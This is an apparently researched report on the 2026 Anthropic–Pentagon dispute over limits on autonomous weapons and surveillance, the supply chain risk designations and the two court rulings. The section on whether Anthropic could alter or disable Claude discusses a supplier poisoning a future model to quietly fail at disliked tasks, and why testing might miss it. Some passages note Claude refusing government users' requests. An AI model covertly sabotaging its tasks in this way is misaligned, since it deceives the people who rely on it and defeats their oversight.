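Anthropic defended this limit mainly by arguing that the models were not reliable enough. A language model can make judgements that its developers did not intend, and the danger grows when it acts with little or no supervision. Unlike a mistake in a summary, which an analyst can correct, an attack on the wrong people cannot be undone. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models reliable enough, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

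He also argued that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". The Pentagon does have rules for them in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. That is close to what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The directive's main requirements are these:

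- Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses force.
- The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
- Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

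But the directive doesn't require a human decision on each attack, and as War on the Rocks points out, it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship.

The word "appropriate" has no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. The article concludes from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

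If that reading is right, Anthropic's ban would have blocked nothing the military was then allowed to do. The Pentagon could say that its own rules already dealt with the danger, so a supplier's ban was unnecessary. Anthropic could answer that a ban that restricts nothing today is easy to sign, and that the Pentagon can change its own rules whenever it likes.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum on accelerating military AI ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid update and asked how the department would manage the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The revision might tighten the rules, as Just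 Security recommends. Still, the order came less than four months after Anthropic's refusal, and it supports the company's view that a directive is a weak guarantee.

A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons would have had its own problems, because the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is unclear. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after spotting it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting targets themselves. A supplier that bans fully autonomous weapons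 and a customer at war could easily disagree.

### The limit on domestic surveillance

Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance relied more on gaps in the law. Like Duffy, Amodei pointed to the records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can buy without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, and in the past nobody had the staff to combine them. AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for a whole population. He argued that, to the extent this is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology.

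He also gave Michael a technical reason, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This reason seems much weaker than the other. Anthropic could presumably reduce over-collection with training and testing, and a more precise model would make surveillance more effective. Campaigners against police facial recognition argued similarly that better accuracy would not settle their objection.

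By Anthropic's own reasoning, better models could eventually make the ban on autonomous weapons unnecessary, but the ban on surveillance would be needed until new laws passed. In a 15 January email, Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. The company later told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The two statements are compatible, but Michael still had some reason to doubt that good test results would have ended the disagreement.

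Michael denied that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans. "We don't want people's privacy intruded", he told Pirate Wires. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the department would then have lost little by accepting the ban. But no statute defines mass domestic surveillance for this purpose, so somebody has to decide what counts. Foreign intelligence databases contain many Americans' messages, as Toh explains, so a supplier might conclude that an ordinary foreign intelligence project violated the ban.

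### Why the Pentagon would not accept the limits

The Pentagon's central argument was that Congress, the courts and the president should set limits on the armed forces, rather than a supplier. Voters can replace the politicians among them but have no such control over Anthropic's executives. A supplier that may forbid lawful uses can in effect set military policy, even where elected officials have chosen not to legislate. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things".

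Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was entitled to choose contractors who shared its vision. In his view, Anthropic was declining to sell a product for two purposes, which any seller may do, and the department could buy elsewhere. The disagreement is partly about whether a general limit agreed in advance amounts to a veto over operations. It looks less like one when the limit is clear and the military knows about it before planning, but the Pentagon's description is fairer when the limit is vague and the supplier interprets it.

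Michael also worried about dependence on Claude, which had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. He recalled in Fortune (2026) that he asked himself what would happen if the software went down, or "some refusal happened", during the next fight. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised they had no alternative supplier.

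This is a strong argument for having several suppliers but a weaker one for "any lawful use", because a contract clause does not prevent an outage, and a model may mistakenly refuse a legitimate request whatever the contract permits. The clause might help with refusals if it also required the supplier to remove the safeguard that caused them, as Bullock believes Google's contract does.

Hegseth added that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He had alternatives, at least for unclassified work. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were on GenAI.mil, and in January he had announced that xAI's Grok would follow. These companies' willingness to sell shows that the Pentagon could find suppliers without Anthropic's limits, but not that their models were reliable enough to choose targets.

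Finally, officials argued that some future weapons will only work if machines make the decisions. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the dispute over autonomous weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would put weapons in space. Michael told Pirate Wires that such a weapon might have 90 seconds to hit a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound. In that time it would have to tell the warhead from a decoy and choose how to intercept it, and nobody can station human operators in orbit to do this. In a Pacific war, an enemy could also cut the radio links that human control depends on. Michael said the military was working out how much autonomy to allow according to the risk.

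### The telephone call

The most disputed episode of the negotiation was an exchange about missiles in early December, which people familiar with the administration described in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and a Claude model could help stop them. Amodei supposedly answered that the Pentagon should contact the company and check, which outraged Michael.

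A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a slightly different account, in which the weapon was an intercontinental nuclear missile, the meeting took place in January, and Amodei's reply amounted to "call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

In court, Michael said the exchange took place at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to a red line. In an earlier memo recommending action against the company, he had called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. In the court's reading, Michael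 had presented an offer to allow exceptions as a demand for control.

Both descriptions could fit the same conversation. A supplier that keeps a general ban but offers to lift it case by case probably considers itself flexible. But a permission that requires a phone call is of little use to an officer with minutes to act, and having to ask for it does give the supplier an approval role. Writing the exception into the contract beforehand solves this, and by February Anthropic said it had agreed to do so for missile defence. Michael himself told Pirate Wires that the company had been amenable to this.

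Autonomy is also easy to justify in missile defence. The targets are machines, there is little time to respond, and the Pentagon's directive already exempts some defensive systems of this kind from senior review. Whatever Amodei said on the telephone question, his answer is weak evidence about weapons that would target people.

### The operation in Venezuela

In February 2026 Axios reported that the US military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela the month before. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic had then questioned this use. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company's leadership had done so "during a time of active military operations", although the existing contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted it. He later explained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a company that supplies the department with operational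 software. The court's summary of his account does not name the operation, but it seems to be the one in Venezuela.

Amodei says Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. No one disputes that, before the department took any action against Anthropic, he told it the company had no objection to the use of its tools in that operation. The court noted that the record does not show what the executive was asking about. It could have been the legality or morality of the operation, or just whether Claude could do the job. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

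On this evidence, someone at Anthropic asked a contractor about a combat operation, but the company did not interfere. Pentagon officials who already feared depending on one supplier learned of the question, and they might reasonably wonder what Anthropic would do if it disliked the answer. But Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified systems, so asking was almost the only way to find out, and it could hardly enforce a usage policy if it were never allowed to ask.

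### The ultimatum

By February each side was making its case in public. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both Amodei and Michael complained about the publicity.

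On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck's account of the meeting is undisputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest Anthropic's models were unsafe or open to sabotage. At the end he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

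Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over private industry for national defence. The government would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

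Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential to it. The court later made the same point, citing the proposal to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

The two threats make more sense as ways to put pressure on a company than as assessments of how dangerous it was. The Pentagon could argue that a government can need a product and still distrust the firm that makes it, which was roughly Michael's worry about dependence. That would explain a decision to take control of the supply or replace the supplier, but not the supply chain risk designation, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. A department that feared hidden sabotage would be taking a great risk if it forced the suspected saboteur to keep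 delivering models.

The Pentagon also sent new contract language, which it called its "best and final" offer. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that Anthropic rejected it. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic was not walking away from the negotiations.

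Anthropic was therefore using voice rather than exit, in Hirschman's terms. Amodei wrote that he would strongly prefer to keep serving the military with the two limits in place. If the department dropped Claude, Anthropic would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations, and would keep its models available in the meantime on the terms it had proposed. He had made similar offers in his emails to Michael. The offer addressed the fear that Anthropic might abandon troops in the middle of a fight. It also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the company was promising to make replacing Claude as easy as possible.

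The deadline passed without an agreement. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

### What the two limits left open

Anthropic's conditions would have allowed most of the military uses of AI that worry people, though the dispute led some of its critics and admirers to see the company as an opponent of military AI. Amodei said in his statement that Claude was already used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

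The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and it did not rule out targeted surveillance of individual Americans. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work and set no limit on its scale. An American agency could have used Claude to search the recorded phone calls of an entire foreign population, like the Palestinian calls that Unit 8200 stored, without clearly crossing the red line. Microsoft's standard terms were broader, since they prohibited mass surveillance of civilians of any nationality. Amodei's reasoning was about protecting democracy from its own government, which explains the difference but offers little to people in other countries.

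Anthropic's weapons limit did not cover any system in which a person chooses the targets. Under Directive 3000.09, software that finds targets, ranks them and recommends when to fire is semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. Claude's reported work in Maven, proposing targets for people to approve, is permitted under both the directive and Anthropic's rule.

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about an attack earlier that year on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines.

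That is a correct reading of the limits if a person approved the target, because they require a human decision but set no standard for how carefully it is made. Anthropic's argument about reliability applies here too, because a model that makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone can also mislead the person who checks its suggestions. How well that person can catch mistakes depends heavily on how much time they have. If Maven can process 5,000 targets in a day, as press reports claim, one officer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. The military presumably has many officers doing this work, but Anthropic's two limits did not require it to.

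## The government's penalties and the two court rulings

At 3.47 p.m. on Friday 27 February 2026, before Anthropic's 5 p.m. deadline to accept "all lawful uses", President Trump posted on his platform Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post on X. By the next Wednesday the government had taken four measures against Anthropic, which differed greatly in whom they bound and how much legal support they had.

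### The four measures

The president's order covered the whole federal government, including agencies that have nothing to do with defence. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which the order would have barred from using Claude to design its website (quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, most of the agencies that stopped using Claude did so within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

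Hegseth's post on X barred contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. In another of Lin's examples, a firm whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor. Read literally, the ban would also have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between keeping their Pentagon contracts and selling Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms.

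On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal supply chain risk designation under Section 3252. It barred Anthropic from serving as a contractor or subcontractor on Pentagon purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other agencies or over contractors whose work does not involve such systems.

He made a second determination the same day under FASCSA. It excluded Claude from the department's information systems, whether the department bought it directly or a contractor used it in work for the department. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

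| Measure | Date | Whom it bound | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order | 27 February | All federal agencies | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings | 27 February | Every company doing business with the US military | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Section 3252 designation | 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
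| FASCSA exclusion | 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the department's information systems | Upheld 2–1 (Washington, September) |

### Two statutes with different wording

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became Section 3252, fearing that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it. FASCSA, passed in 2018, has a similar definition, with two differences that later mattered. The threat can come from "any person", and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

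Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. FASCSA normally also requires him to warn the supplier and let it respond before he acts. He can postpone this step if he finds an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth did.

The government had rarely used either law publicly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted that the government had never publicly designated a company under Section 3252. Its only public use of FASCSA had been in 2025, against the software company Acronis AG.

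FASCSA is also why Anthropic filed two court cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California. A supplier can challenge a FASCSA exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and must do so within 60 days. Anthropic could challenge the other three measures in an ordinary trial court.

### The risk memo of 2 March

The official reasons for excluding Anthropic came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company since December. He finished it on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

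In the part of the memo about technology, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it thought the military had crossed a red line. He also warned that Claude could "drift", meaning it might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

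The rest was about Anthropic's conduct. In Michael's account, the department could manage the risk at first, but it grew in steps. Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for what he called an approval role in operations, and questioned a use of Claude during a military operation. It also used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

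The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who would not have had a stake in the negotiation. Michael told the California court that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation, but he did not claim that anyone had amended the regulations. The only earlier assessment in the government's file was a contractor's due diligence report. It was dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

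### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

Michael's most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation, failed in the California case. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government's file did not describe any technical means of doing so, even in outline. Anthropic also explained that a deployed model is static, so it cannot change on its own.

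Michael's position changed within a week. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The government lawyers' remaining fear was that Anthropic might poison its next model, meaning train it to fail at tasks the company dislikes. A supplier could in principle do this, and nobody can reliably detect it by inspecting the model's parameters. Anthropic answered that each new model is tested before the military uses it. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people, and the department then decides whether to deploy it. The government offered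 no evidence that these tests would miss a poisoned model. It had also searched for malicious changes in the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim to have found any.

Anthropic's answer is convincing about the model already in service but less so about later ones, because testers can only try the situations they think of. A model that performed slightly worse in one rare kind of mission might still pass their tests. But the Pentagon would face that risk with any supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's distrust was the only thing specific to Anthropic.

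### The March injunction

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. It suspended the first three measures and restored the situation before Trump's post. Under the order, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

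The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. So from April, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could continue to exclude it.

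### The August judgment: retaliation for speech

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment, which bars it from punishing people for what they say.

Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin relied largely on the government's own words to assess motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had assessed the risk. Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

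The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause silently. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the two restrictions had been in force for two years without worrying the department. She also noticed that the government's lawyers now feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Signing would not have removed that risk, yet Hegseth had offered on 24 February to drop the threat if the company signed.

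At the hearing, the government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

### Missing process and the meaning of sabotage

Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. It had labelled an American company a security threat and barred it from federal work without first telling it why or hearing its reply. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the Section 3252 designation only after it had sued. With advance notice, the company could have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models before Hegseth decided.

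Lin held that Congress meant Section 3252 to address covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad" because it would let the secretary treat any stubborn supplier as a potential adversary. Hegseth had also failed to explain why less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract, would not work, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires.

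The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest penalty to rule on. The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but the government had refused to agree to an order blocking it.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the health department, on one claim, because Anthropic had not shown that they had taken more than interim steps.

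In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued against Lin's judgment on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to replace a supplier, and Lin repeatedly accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. It is harder to see how the uncertainty justifies forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its own customer service.

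### A security threat the government kept talking to

On 2 March, Michael described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei what appears to be a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

The government also wanted access to Anthropic's best model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Lin cites news reports from about that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to deploy Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules so that other agencies could use it.

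Lin took all this as evidence that nobody really believed Anthropic would sabotage its products. The government can reply that using a model to look for software flaws is less dangerous than relying on it in combat. That may be true, but it does not explain Michael's email, which was about the military contract itself.

The email is less clear evidence of retaliation for speech. If Michael would still have signed a deal with a company that had publicly criticised the department, the contract terms may have mattered to him more than the criticism. Lin's explanation was that negotiators were working quietly towards a deal while their superiors punished the company in public.

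### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

The judges in Washington were divided at the hearing on 19 May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas argued that evidence about the current model settled little because the AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

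On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it; Trump had appointed both. Katsas gave three reasons why the department could reasonably doubt Claude. First, Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, both by blocking particular tasks and by training it to follow broad principles. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

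Katsas then had to fit this into the statute. He wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reading, a company can manipulate its own product openly and for ethical reasons, by training it to refuse.

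Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key parts of its interpretation from a dictionary, while Congress's own statements about the law describe different threats. The text also gives a reason to doubt the majority's reading, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the examples before it. The majority's reading is at least plausible, though, because Congress already had the older definition when it wrote FASCSA and replaced "an adversary" with "any person".

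Its use of the facts seems weaker. The California court examined only one refusal in detail, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that refusal involved the commercial version of Claude. Before any of the penalties, Amodei had also assured the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

The reading also covers many suppliers. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms at the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

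### Why the majority saw no retaliation

Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a $200 million contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January and acted only after he refused the clause. Katsas dismissed the insults in Hegseth's post as rhetoric and saw its substance as a complaint about contract terms.

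Katsas ruled out Anthropic's advocacy as the cause of the penalties because it was old, and Lin ruled out its restrictions for the same reason. The new event was Amodei's statement of 26 February, in which he refused the clause and publicly criticized the department, so the timing cannot show which provoked the penalties. Michael gave both as reasons in his memo. The burden of proof therefore mattered a good deal, because Lin required the government to show that it would have acted without the speech, while Katsas looked to Anthropic for proof that the speech had caused the exclusion.

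The majority found that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then letting the company contest it.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

According to Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote Reason's report, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that FASCSA did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip, since that position would have put her on the majority's side of the main statutory question.

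Volokh's version also fits what she told the lawyers in May. According to Axios, she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show some, and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach". Those remarks suggest she would require something closer to hostile intent before calling a supplier a risk.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures. Lin could not review the FASCSA exclusion because Congress reserved such cases for the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit was not asked to rule on the president's order, the ban on contractors or the Section 3252 designation. Neither court hears appeals from the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

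The statutory findings are compatible because one law covers adversaries who subvert systems, while the other covers any person who might manipulate them. Anthropic can fall under the second without falling under the first. The measures also differed in breadth. Someone could accept all of Katsas's opinion and still agree with Lin that the Pentagon had no right to tell contractors whom to deal with outside their military work.

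The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, and most of the reasoning for each came from Michael's memo. Hegseth could have acted lawfully in one and retaliated in the other, but that would be strange. The courts also disagreed about whether notice after the event was enough. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That decision held that the government must normally give notice before it applies such a label.

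The legal site Lawfare warned at the outset that Hegseth's public statements might cause the government to lose its case. They did in California but made no difference to the outcome in Washington.

### The appeals and the position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, instead of a three-judge panel, to rehear the case en banc. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

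Appeals courts rarely grant such rehearings. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the D.C. Circuit to grant this one, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold at both sides' request while they waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The September ruling removes the original reason for waiting, though a rehearing could prolong the delay. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against the August judgment. Lin refused to suspend her order for even seven days because the government had been under the injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

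Unless one of these appeals changes the outcome, civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic, and defence contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and any work contractors do for it.

### What a supplier risks by refusing

Neither court suggested that Anthropic had to accept the clause. An American company may decline to sell to the military, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. When Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract, the Pentagon found other suppliers and did not penalise the company.

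Anthropic was more exposed because the military was already using Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority saw the danger in Claude's "continued integration" into the department's systems, a danger that doesn't arise for a company that has never sold to the Pentagon. An existing supplier that rejects new terms can lose more than the disputed contract, because a FASCSA exclusion also covers subcontracts. If the Pentagon had only ended its own agreement with Anthropic, Palantir could have kept using Claude in military software. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules could not address this subcontractor risk, though Michael's memo had not mentioned the risk.

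Deciding whether to speak publicly about a refusal has also become harder. Anthropic's publicity was the basis of its strongest claim in California, but it did not protect the company in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising their disputes with the department.

Anthropic had taken the obvious precaution of settling the limits before the Pentagon came to depend on its product, but the Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic remove them.

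## What the refusal cost Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic could lose the disputed contract, worth up to $200 million over two years, without much trouble, but the penalties threatened far more. The day after Hegseth announced them, Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have to give up stakes in Anthropic worth billions of dollars. Fortune also said the dispute cast doubt on a possible stock market listing. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, taken at face value, would have cut the company off from a supplier of chips vital to its survival. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* carried a warning that losing every corporate customer with Pentagon business would be "a death blow".

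### What Anthropic told the court it would lose

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, three of its executives gave the California court written estimates of the damage. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length from the declaration of the finance chief, Krishna Rao. His team estimated the company-wide loss by considering how customers might interpret the penalties. Read narrowly, the penalties barred customers from using Claude in Pentagon work but nowhere else. Some customers, most likely defence contractors, might instead take what Rao called the "maximal" reading, that doing any business with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. The team adjusted its estimate for how likely each customer was to take the maximal reading.

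The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the amounts:

| Revenue at risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year |
| All expected public sector business | more than $500 million a year |
| 2026 revenue from work for the Pentagon (narrow reading) | hundreds of millions of dollars |
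| 2026 revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50–100% of it |
| 2026 revenue across the whole company | "multiple billions of dollars" |

These estimates overlap, so they cannot be added together, and they leave out later years. Anthropic's public sector business had grown fourfold between December and January, and the company expected it to bring in several billion dollars within five years. Unnamed insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the long-term loss at tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts.

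Rao also worried that losing customers would deter investors, and that doubts about Anthropic's funding would then drive away more customers. Anthropic was vulnerable because it could not pay for its own growth. It had earned a little over $5 billion in its commercial history and had raised more than $60 billion in outside funding.

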